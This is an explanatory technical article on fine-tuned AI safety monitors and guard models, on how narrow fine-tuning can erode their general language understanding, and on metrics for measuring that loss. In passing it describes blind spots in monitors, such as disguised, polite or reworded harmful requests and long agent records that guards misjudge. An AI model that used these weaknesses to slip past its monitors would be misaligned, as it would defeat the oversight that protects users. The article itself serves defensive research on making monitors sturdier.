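# Fine-tuning safety monitors and the loss of general language understanding

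## What safety monitors are and why they are fine-tuned

A safety monitor is a model, or part of a model, that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions and flags harmful ones. Companies run monitors alongside their chatbots and AI agents, and a flag can block a reply, send a conversation to a human reviewer or stop an agent before its next action. Most monitors today start out as general language models, which learn to predict text from a very large body of writing and can then answer questions, translate or summarise. Developers often fine-tune such a model, training it further on the single task of flagging harm. This usually makes it cheaper to run and more accurate on text that resembles the training examples. It can also weaken the general understanding of language that made the model a good starting point, though researchers disagree about how often that happens.

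*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's monitor of the same name, illustrates a monitor's job with a short exchange. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under "criminal planning", one of six categories of harm in Llama Guard's policy (the written rule that sets out what a monitor must flag). Llama Guard takes in the policy, the exchange and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. It then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" and a code for the category. To build the monitor, Meta's staff labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses and used three quarters of them to train Llama 2 7B, a general model with seven billion weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

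Current monitors are trained on far more data. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million samples, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and added a middle verdict, "controversial", for content that some services would allow and others would not. The French company Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. It has only three billion weights but was trained on 54.1 million samples, according to its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026).

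### Four ways to build a monitor

The quickest way to build a safety monitor is to tell a general model in a prompt what to flag. A prompted monitor needs no training data, and its owner can change the policy by editing the prompt. Guard models, such as Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral, are separate models that developers have fine-tuned for monitoring. Some guard models are encoders, which are small networks that read a text in one pass and return labels instead of generating text.

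A monitor can also reuse computation the main model already does. As the main model processes a message, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A developer can retrain a copy of the final layer to output a verdict and share the earlier layers with the main model. Or the developer can leave all the weights unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier (often just a weighted sum) that takes the activations as input.

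In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built all four kinds of monitor at Anthropic to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They trained all but the prompted monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Their separate guard models came in several sizes, and the largest of the small ones added about 25% to the main model's computation. A single retrained layer detected harm about as well as that guard and added perhaps 4%. The better probes detected harm at a level between that of guards adding 2% and 9%, and the probe among them that used the least computation added around 0.1%. The figures for that probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the architecture secret. The test used prompts from human attackers who had been trying to beat different monitors, so the ranking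 might change if attackers targeted these monitors directly.

### Fine-tuning, SFT, RL and LoRA

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The base model is the model the developer started from, and it is the right comparison for judging what a guard has lost through fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples with fixed answers, and each training step shifts the model's weights to make the given answer more probable. A monitor's answer can be a single token (a word or piece of a word). In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models to reply "1" or "0" and computed the training error on that token.

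In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. In Martin and Roger's RL runs, the model reasoned in writing, then gave a score from 0 to 100. It was rewarded whenever the score fell on the correct side of 50. Developers also combine SFT and RL. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained *AdaGuard*, a guard from the bank Capital One, using SFT to establish the output format and basic reasoning, then RL on a harder mix of cases.

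LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, using either SFT or RL. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix *W*, which has about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 32 (the setting Martin and Roger used) trains a 4,096 by 32 matrix *B* and a 32 by 4,096 matrix *A*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*, where *BA* is multiplied by a scaling constant. Together, *B* and *A* have 262,144 trainable numbers, 1.6% as many as *W*. The model's behaviour can still change a great deal because every input also passes through the added matrices.

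### How to score a monitor

Suppose that a monitor reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful messages that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate and is low if either is low:

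F1 = 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 45 + 20) = 0.71

Papers often print this as 71. F1 depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless messages. If there were 9,000 harmless messages instead of 900 and the two rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise 450 false alarms and F1 would drop to 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.67 on a test set that is half harmful, so a monitor with a middling F1 can still be very poor at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

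All of these numbers also depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. One measure that doesn't is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

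AUROC gives little weight to the low false positive rates that monitors need. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate would raise 50,000 false alarms a day, which would make it hardly usable. Yet false positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the graph's width. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

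### Why developers specialise monitors

The most obvious reason is computing power, since a monitor has to read harmless messages too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guards that Anthropic trained to block dangerous requests. They added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model they protected, even after Anthropic had switched to a smaller base model to save money. OpenAI's internal monitor, Safety Reasoner, reads a policy and reasons about it in writing. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that such reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's computing power in some launches. A common remedy is to have a monitor that needs little computing power read everything and pass only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, works this way and adds about 1% to computing power, according to Anthropic's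 *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

Speed matters too, because users wait while a monitor reads. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) timed their encoder, which has 145 million weights, at 0.019 seconds per request. WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion weights, took 0.744 seconds. Size explains only part of the difference, because a guard with eight billion weights took 0.051 seconds in the same test. The rest probably comes from how much text a monitor writes before it completes its verdict.

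Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared models on speed and accuracy. Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion weights, took an average of 0.83 seconds per item and reached an F1 of 73.7 on policies they had written for the test. Gemma 4 26B, a general model working from a prompt, took 3.91 seconds and reached 88.8. These two models differ in size and generation as well as training, so the gaps in speed and accuracy cannot be attributed to specialisation. AdaGuard, built on a smaller Gemma 4 model, scored 86.6 in 2.64 seconds with its written reasoning switched off.

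Specialised monitors also give an operator a usable score. Shieldstral, for instance, answers a yes/no question about a text, and its score compares the raw values *z* that the network assigns to the two possible answers:

*s* = exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub>))

The default threshold is 0.5, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise it. In 2023, the need for a usable score was a strong argument for fine-tuning. When Inan and colleagues tried Llama 2 7B as a monitor without fine-tuning, it produced only malformed answers, so they could not get a score from it. Current general models follow a format much better, as the Gemma result suggests, but two obstacles remain. Companies that sell access to a model may withhold the probabilities it assigns to its output. And when a model reasons before giving a verdict, the probability of the final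 "1" or "0" no longer reflects its confidence, which is why Martin and Roger asked their reasoning models to state a number.

The strongest argument for training may be robustness to known misuse. People who want forbidden help disguise their requests with role-play, ciphers or rare languages, and a developer can generate thousands of such disguises and train on them. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which then held up against attempts left out of the training data, including some that used strategies absent from that data. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In a post promoting the more flexible approach of reasoning from a written policy, OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

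### Why specialisation might cost something

A monitor has to judge texts and policies that its developer did not have during training. Policies differ between services and change over time. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* points out that the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform. A traditional classifier learns its rule from labelled examples instead of a written policy, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. Guards such as Llama Guard and Shieldstral take the policy as part of their input, but this does not guarantee that their verdicts follow it.

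Shieldstral's developers tested this on 52 harm categories that they designed separately from the training categories, and report an F1 of 91.3. This is good evidence that the guard can apply new definitions, but weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of text, because a language model produced the test items by rewriting harmless passages.

The most alarming results come from new kinds of text. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on ATBench, a collection of long records of AI agents at work, in which the harm may be in one action among many. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 7.3 and the two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 9.8 and 8.3, while OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 scored 66.5. On ordinary prompts, the smaller Qwen3Guard scores between 75 and 85, so a guard can look excellent on chat and be nearly useless on agent records. These results don't establish whether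 fine-tuning caused the low scores, because *UniGuard* compared finished products, and a base model with 0.6 billion weights may never have been able to follow a long agent record.

Splitting "general language understanding" into three abilities makes it easier to find out what training has taken away. The first is broad knowledge and skill, such as knowing facts, reading Swahili or doing arithmetic. The second is following a new instruction, which for a monitor mostly means answering only the question in the current prompt. The third is grasping the meaning of unfamiliar text, such as recognizing that a line in a software log means customer records were stolen, even though every training example was a chat. Losing any of these abilities is different from the better-known finding that fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals, which concerns what the model is willing to write rather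 than how well it understands text.

A monitor can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that reasons from a written policy, with its base model, gpt-oss. On an exam in 14 languages, the larger guard scored 80.9 and its base 81.3 at the highest reasoning setting, so the guard kept its knowledge. When applying several policies at once, the job it was trained for, it got every policy right in 46.3% of its answers, against 32.5% for the base. But the guards did worse than their bases in a test where a system message forbade the model to write a certain phrase and a user tried to trick it into doing so. The larger guard obeyed the system message 81% of the time and its base 91%, while the smaller guard obeyed it 64% of the time and its base 79%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which the guard is not meant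 for, and could not explain the drop.

Martin and Roger found a starker case after much narrower training. They fine-tuned a model to recognise harmful requests, then showed it similar requests and asked whether the user was French. The model still answered "yes" for the harmful requests, although it had answered the question correctly before the fine-tuning.

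## Why narrow training can damage general understanding

Fine-tuning may have overwritten weights that the model needed to understand the question when it mistook harmful users for French ones. Or the model may still have been able to answer the question, but treated the request as another training example. Fine-tuning can also change how a monitor represents familiar inputs without making the matching change for unfamiliar ones, or teach it a crude cue instead of the rule the developer intended. Researchers have a theory for each of these four faults, and the theories predict failures in different places.

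### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the new examples alone. If a monitor's training data contains no Swahili, a change that ruins the model's Swahili does not increase that error, so nothing in the procedure prevents it. An old ability can then decline sharply, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

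Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They turned one collection of images into several tasks by scrambling the pixels, with a different fixed scramble for each task, and trained a network on the tasks one after another. With ordinary training, performance on the first task got worse as soon as the second began. They then tried a penalty for moving weights away from their old values. When every weight carried the same penalty, the network remembered the first task much better but could not learn the second properly. Their solution, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes the penalty larger for the weights that matter most to the old task:

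*L*(*θ*) = *L*<sub>B</sub>(*θ*) + Σ<sub>i</sub> (*λ*/2) *F*<sub>i</sub> (*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *θ*<sub>A,i</sub>)²

- *L*(*θ*) is the total that training tries to reduce, and *θ* stands for all the network's weights.
- *L*<sub>B</sub>(*θ*) is the error on the new task B. For a guard model, B is flagging harm.
- *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the current value of weight number i, and *θ*<sub>A,i</sub> is its value at the end of training on the old task A. For a guard, A is everything the base model learned.
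- *F*<sub>i</sub> is the importance of that weight to task A.
- *λ* sets how much the old task counts against the new one.

*F*<sub>i</sub> comes from the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, a developer runs the model on examples of the old task, computes how steeply the log-probability of the answer changes with the weight, squares that slope and averages over the examples. For one standard set of images, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples gave a reasonably stable estimate. Moving a weight with an importance of 100 by 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as moving a weight with an importance of 1 by 1. With this penalty, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones.

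The EWC formula also helps to explain the damage. Close to the point where training on the old task ended, *F*<sub>i</sub> matches the curvature of the old task's error. The penalty is therefore a rough estimate of how much that error will rise, and it depends on which weights move and how far. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that new training tends to change the weights in ways that harm the old task. Nearly 10% of the weight change lay along the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive. Random changes of the same size did negligible harm. The pattern appeared even when the old task was recognising images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

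Peng and colleagues attribute this to depth. Training leaves a deep network's weight matrices with a few dominant directions, which affect both how sensitive the old task is to weight changes and how training on the new task updates the weights. Their proof covers only deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers, and their experiments are small. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a small change in the weights, such as one made with LoRA, as proof that the model has lost little general understanding.

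It's harder to predict which abilities will be lost first. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) studied features, the patterns inside a network that stand for some property of the input. The features that degraded most overlapped heavily with others and were weakly represented. If large language models behave the same way, a rare language is at more risk than English grammar. EWC may not help much with rare abilities, because its user has to choose examples that represent the old task, and it gives little protection to abilities missing from those examples.

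### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs, even for the task it is learning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) divide a network into the layers that turn an input into features and a final layer, the head, that turns those features into an answer. They compare training only the head with training the whole network.

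A model with three weights is enough to show the problem. It takes two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and computes

output = *v*(*b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are the pretrained features and *v* is the head. Suppose the correct answer is always *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. Pretraining has produced ideal features, *b*<sub>1</sub> = *b*<sub>2</sub> = 1, and *v* starts at 0. The only training case is *x* = (1, 0), and its target is 1. In a monitor, *x*<sub>1</sub> might be evidence of harm in a chat and *x*<sub>2</sub> evidence of harm in a software log, and the training data would contain only chats.

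If the developer trains only *v*, it rises to 1. The output on the unseen input (0, 1) is then 1 × 1 = 1, which is correct.

Now suppose that the developer trains all three weights by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the error measured as ½(*vb*<sub>1</sub> − 1)², the weights change at these rates:

d*v*/d*t* = (1 − *vb*<sub>1</sub>)*b*<sub>1</sub>

d*b*<sub>1</sub>/d*t* = (1 − *vb*<sub>1</sub>)*v*

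d*b*<sub>2</sub>/d*t* = 0

The weight *b*<sub>2</sub> stays at 1 because *x*<sub>2</sub> is zero in the training case. Multiplying the first equation by *v* and the second by *b*<sub>1</sub> gives the same right-hand side, so *v*² and *b*<sub>1</sub>² grow at the same rate. Their difference, *v*² − *b*<sub>1</sub>², keeps its starting value of 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when *vb*<sub>1</sub> = 1. Putting *v* = 1/*b*<sub>1</sub> into the conserved difference gives

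*b*<sub>1</sub>⁴ − *b*<sub>1</sub>² − 1 = 0

so *b*<sub>1</sub>² ≈ 1.618, *b*<sub>1</sub> ≈ 1.272 and *v* ≈ 0.786. The model fits the training case exactly, since 1.272 × 0.786 = 1. On the unseen input its output is 0.786 × 1 = 0.786, which is 21% too low. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the chat and pass the log.

The error arises because *b*<sub>1</sub> grew during training, which left *v* too small, and *b*<sub>2</sub> did not grow to compensate. Testing on more chats would never reveal the error. Stopping early would not help either, because *v* climbs steadily from 0 to 0.786 and is closest to the right value at the end. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts at random, training the whole network leaves some error on unfamiliar inputs at every point in training, whereas training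 only the head leaves none.

The effect also appeared in real image classifiers. On familiar images, average accuracy was 85% after training the whole network and 83% after training only the head. On unfamiliar images, training the whole network gave 59%, compared with 66% for the head alone. Training the whole network was still more accurate on two test sets that closely copied the familiar data, and it could also be more accurate when the pretrained features were poor. The theory therefore predicts the largest loss for a guard with a strong base model and very unfamiliar inputs. The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the accuracy results. In the only data set for which Kumar and colleagues report distances in the main text, features moved only slightly more for familiar images (0.0188) than for unfamiliar ones (0.0167).

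The amount of distortion depends heavily on the head's starting value. If *v* starts at 1 in the example, the weights don't change, so there is no distortion. If it starts at 0.9, the unseen output ends at about 0.954. A guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" reuses its base model's output layer, which may already be close to right. An encoder with a new classification layer starts much nearer to *v* = 0, so on this theory it should be distorted more.

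### Shortcut learning

A model can also fail because its training data never showed it the intended rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the shapes changed corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position and ignore what they looked like. Shortcut learning means learning a surface feature like this instead of the intended concept.

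For a monitor, the surface feature could be alarming vocabulary. Suppose every harmful training example contains words such as "kill" or "bomb" and no harmless example does. The rules "flag harmful requests" and "flag alarming words" then classify every training example the same way, so they have the same training error. They differ only on cases missing from the data, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program or a politely worded request for help stalking someone.

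A small calculation shows why training might make a monitor rely on words more than meaning. If each text is described by two signals, one for its words and one for its meaning, and the word signal is three times as strong, harmful training examples are (3, 1) and harmless ones are (−3, −1). If the monitor scores texts with a weighted sum whose weights both start at zero, every training step adds a multiple of (3, 1), so the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1. A politely worded harmful request is (−3, 1), and its score is proportional to 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8. The monitor passes it, despite classifying every training example correctly. If the base model instead represents meaning three times as strongly as words, the score is proportional to +8 and the monitor flags the request. A better base model may therefore offer some protection.

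More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large collections contain shortcuts, and that a test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose them. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise particular hospitals, partly from a metal token visible on the X-rays, and did badly on scans from new hospitals. Their paper doesn't discuss safety monitors, so the alarming-words case is only an illustration. If it does happen, the guard may do worse than its base model on polite requests without having forgotten anything.

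### Answering the wrong question

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) offer another explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. A language model has to infer from its input which task to perform. After fine-tuning, it may wrongly infer from the input's appearance that the task is the one it was fine-tuned on, and so not use the ability it needs. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha and colleagues support this explanation with the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

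One way to make the idea precise is to write the model's answer *y* to an input *x* as a mixture over possible tasks *T*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>T</sub> *p*(*T* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *T*)

The first factor is how strongly the input points to each task, and the second is how the model would perform that task. Fine-tuning may change only the first. Suppose a base model gives "flag harm" a 1% share when a prompt asks about nationality, and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of that task by 1,000. The share rises to 91%, so the model mostly judges harm instead of answering the question about nationality. If the input is so unlike the training data that the share started at one in a million, the same change raises it to only 0.1%.

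If a model mistakes which task it should do, the harm should be greatest when the text is familiar and the question is new. Martin and Roger asked a new question, about nationality, on familiar requests. Feature distortion does its harm in almost the opposite case, when a familiar question is asked about unfamiliar text.

Palit and colleagues show how training can hide knowledge without destroying it. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented biographies, then only on biographies of new people. The answers for the new people all came from one half of the possible answers, and the old facts the researchers tracked had answers in the other half. Recall of the old facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. It then partly recovered, although the old facts never reappeared in training, and much later it declined slowly and permanently.

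Their explanation starts from the fact that similar questions have similar representations inside the network. In a simplified model, the representation *h* of every old fact moves at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = −*α* *δ*

where *α* measures how much the questions have in common and *δ* is the average error gradient on the new facts. Because all the new answers lie in the same half, the errors agree, and every old representation shifts in the same direction. The new answers now outscore the old ones, but the differences between the old facts survive. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on new facts. Removing a single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling,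 while removing a random direction did nothing.

A guard's training data seems well suited to producing such a shift, because the examples tend to share one prompt template and the verdicts may be limited to two words. Guards are less likely to show the recovery. OLMo recovered its old facts only when the new ones were arbitrary. When it learned the makers of real products, where the type of product hints at the maker, the old facts stayed hidden. Harmful texts also share features that predict the verdict, so a guard's hidden abilities would probably stay hidden too. This inference is tentative because it extrapolates from one small model and a test of factual recall.

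### Erased, unreachable or never learned

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model has lost an ability or merely stopped using it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy from step 150, and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. The copies could not have worked out an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

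The same test is weaker for a skill such as applying a new policy, because the retraining examples might teach the skill afresh. A control would help: give the same examples to a comparable model that never had the skill, and see whether the guard learns faster. The main observations that separate the cases are these:

| Observation | Unreachable | Erased | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model on the same test | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
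| Guard with a reworded prompt | May succeed | Fails | Fails |
| Probe on the guard's activations | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Brief retraining on other examples | Fast recovery | Little faster than the control | No faster than the control |

A shortcut doesn't fit neatly into any column. The guard never learned the intended rule, but the base model may well be able to apply it, and a probe might still detect the meaning of the text in the guard's activations. A telling test is whether the guard improves after training on harmless texts that contain alarming words and harmful texts that don't.

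Probe results also need careful interpretation, because a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, and a failed linear probe doesn't rule out information stored nonlinearly. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a loss "shallow" if a linear probe can still read the old task and "deep" if it can't. They found negligible deep forgetting in pretrained image models. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, also worked with images and recovered many features that seemed to have vanished, though recovery got harder as they trained on more tasks. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) reports similar evidence from text. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with only its output layer protected scored 12.1 after a series of tasks, although partway through the series a probe on its activations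 had still scored 85.5 on the earlier tasks.

Longer training may erase an ability that shorter training only hides. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. Its written French broke down before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that. Until then, a little French training quickly restored the language. In experiments with an artificial grammar, the time until outputs changed was proportional to 1/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate (the size of each training step). The time until representations eroded was proportional to 1/*η*². Tripling the learning rate would therefore change the outputs three times sooner and erode the representations nine times sooner.

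Luo and colleagues attribute the slow erosion to random noise that accumulates over many updates, while Peng and colleagues found that random changes do little harm. These findings can be compatible. Peng and colleagues tracked the error in the old task's outputs early in the new training, so much of the sharp damage they saw could be loss of access. The separation between the two timescales is less certain in larger models. In code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, Luo and colleagues saw it only in some cases.

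How to repair a guard depends on whether fine-tuning erased an ability or only made it unreachable. A better prompt or a short round of retraining might restore an unreachable ability, while restoring an erased one probably means going back to the base model. In both cases, the guard misses the same harmful messages until someone repairs it.

### The size of the loss

None of these theories predicts how much a modern guard will forget. The exact results come from linear networks and other simplified models, and most of the experiments use images, invented facts or artificial grammars. A guard with billions of weights may have enough capacity to learn its task without disturbing much of what it already knows. Its developers may also have mixed general text into the training data, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found greatly reduces forgetting.

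Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that the training method and learning rate strongly affect how much a model forgets. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and then tested them on the other tasks. SFT caused more forgetting than RL. It typically needed a high learning rate to do well on the target task, which often led to severe forgetting. At a tenth of that rate, the models forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with more passes through the data. Two developers who start from the same base model and labelled examples could therefore end up with guards that have lost very different amounts of general understanding.

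## How to measure what a monitor has lost

To measure how much a guard has lost, a developer has to test both the guard and its base model on the same items, with the base model prompted to do the guard's job. The loss can't be measured from the guard's score alone. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on prompts from published collections to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study, many of which disguised harmful requests as business or research questions. Young didn't test the general model from which Alibaba made the guard, and it might have done just as badly on those prompts.

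For a fair comparison, the base model needs the full policy in its prompt, because the guard has already learned from thousands of labelled examples what counts as a violation. The wording of the prompt matters too. In Young's test, the accuracy of Google's guard ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates. A developer who tries only one bad prompt on the base model will underrate it and may overlook what the guard has lost, so it's worth trying several prompts on a separate set of items and keeping the best.

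Sometimes the starting model is already a safety monitor. Pham and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3Guard further and compared the result with the original. This comparison isolates the effect of their training but leaves out any general language understanding that Qwen3Guard had already lost.

The four measurements below all use a monitor's outputs. Researchers can also compare the internal activations of the two models with measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA).

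### Retention on general benchmarks

Retention is the share of the base model's score on general tests that the guard keeps. On OpenAI's exam in 14 languages, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard kept 99.5% of its base model's score at the highest reasoning setting. At the lowest setting, the guard outscored its base, 78.1 to 74.1 (OpenAI, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). A developer who tests at only one setting could therefore be wrong about whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the score.

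Averages can also hide a loss in a rare ability. In Yoruba, at the highest setting, the larger guard scored 60.2, down from 62.4 for its base, which is much more than the average drop. The smaller guard gained 2.5 points in Yoruba, so the drop may be noise, but reports should still list rare languages separately.

Retention tests, which compare a monitor's scores on general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, are good at detecting broad damage but poor at detecting a failure that appears only on text like the training data. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 42,000 examples of cyber harm. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam of knowledge and reasoning, went from 59.5% to 59.6%, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, went from 85.4% to 85.6%. The same kind of training still produced models that kept judging harm when the prompt asked about nationality.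 The benchmark questions look nothing like the training conversations, so they don't trigger that mistake.

### The excess generalization gap

A monitor's generalization gap is its score on familiar inputs minus its score on unfamiliar ones. The excess gap is the guard's gap minus the base model's:

excess gap = (*G*<sub>fam</sub> − *G*<sub>unf</sub>) − (*B*<sub>fam</sub> − *B*<sub>unf</sub>)

*G* is the guard's score and *B* the base model's. Subtracting the base model's gap allows for the possibility that the unfamiliar items are simply harder. Here is a hypothetical example with two guards made from one base model:

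| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap | Excess gap | Change on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 74% | 6 | | |
| Guard A | 92% | 70% | 22 | 16 | −4 |
| Guard B | 92% | 80% | 12 | 6 | +6 |

Both guards have a larger gap than the base model, but only guard A has lost anything on unfamiliar inputs. Guard B improved on both kinds of input and simply improved more on the familiar kind. Rearranging the formula makes the reason clear:

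excess gap = (*G*<sub>fam</sub> − *B*<sub>fam</sub>) − (*G*<sub>unf</sub> − *B*<sub>unf</sub>)

The excess gap is the gain on familiar inputs minus the gain on unfamiliar ones, which is 12 − (−4) = 16 for guard A and 12 − 6 = 6 for guard B. Guard B has a positive gap even though it improved on unfamiliar inputs, so a positive gap doesn't prove a loss, and anyone who reports the gap should also report the change on unfamiliar inputs. The gap is still useful as a warning that results on familiar inputs can overstate the improvement. A team that tested guard B only on familiar inputs would expect a gain of 12 points and get 6 on unfamiliar ones.

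The subtraction fails when the unfamiliar items are too hard for the base model. If the base model scores 52% on a yes/no test where half the items are harmful, a guard that has lost all its language understanding will still score about 50%. The developer needs unfamiliar items on which the base model does well.

"Unfamiliar" also covers very different things, such as a new language, a new file format or a new kind of harm. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A guard's score on one set of agent records is good evidence of its accuracy on similar records but weak evidence of its accuracy on Swahili chats, so a developer needs several unfamiliar sets, each scored separately.

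### Paired-instruction tests

Most harmful texts break most policies, so a monitor can do well on an ordinary test without using its policy. In a paired-instruction test, the monitor classifies the same input under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and it passes only if both verdicts are right. For example, a photograph showing nudity in a medical context might be allowed on a medical education site and forbidden on a family service.

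Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built such a test from 265 images and 2,000 combinations of image and policy. Their Policy Shift Score puts items with the same image and risk category into a group *g*, and lists every pair in the group whose right answers differ:

score = average over groups *g* of (pairs in *g* with both verdicts right) / (pairs in *g*)

A monitor that gives an image the same verdict under every policy gets exactly one verdict right in each pair, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50% and its Policy Shift Score is 0%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give a Policy Shift Score of about 25%.

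The guard GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an F1 of 59.2 and a Policy Shift Score of 3.2, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model, scored similarly, at 61.0 and 2.4. A low score therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning harmed the guard unless the guard's own base model scores higher.

For text, a developer can make pairs by deleting a rule from a policy. *LPG* (2026) describes a test that removes only the rule a text violates, so that the right verdict changes from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed to follow custom policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, though it isn't DynaGuard's base model.

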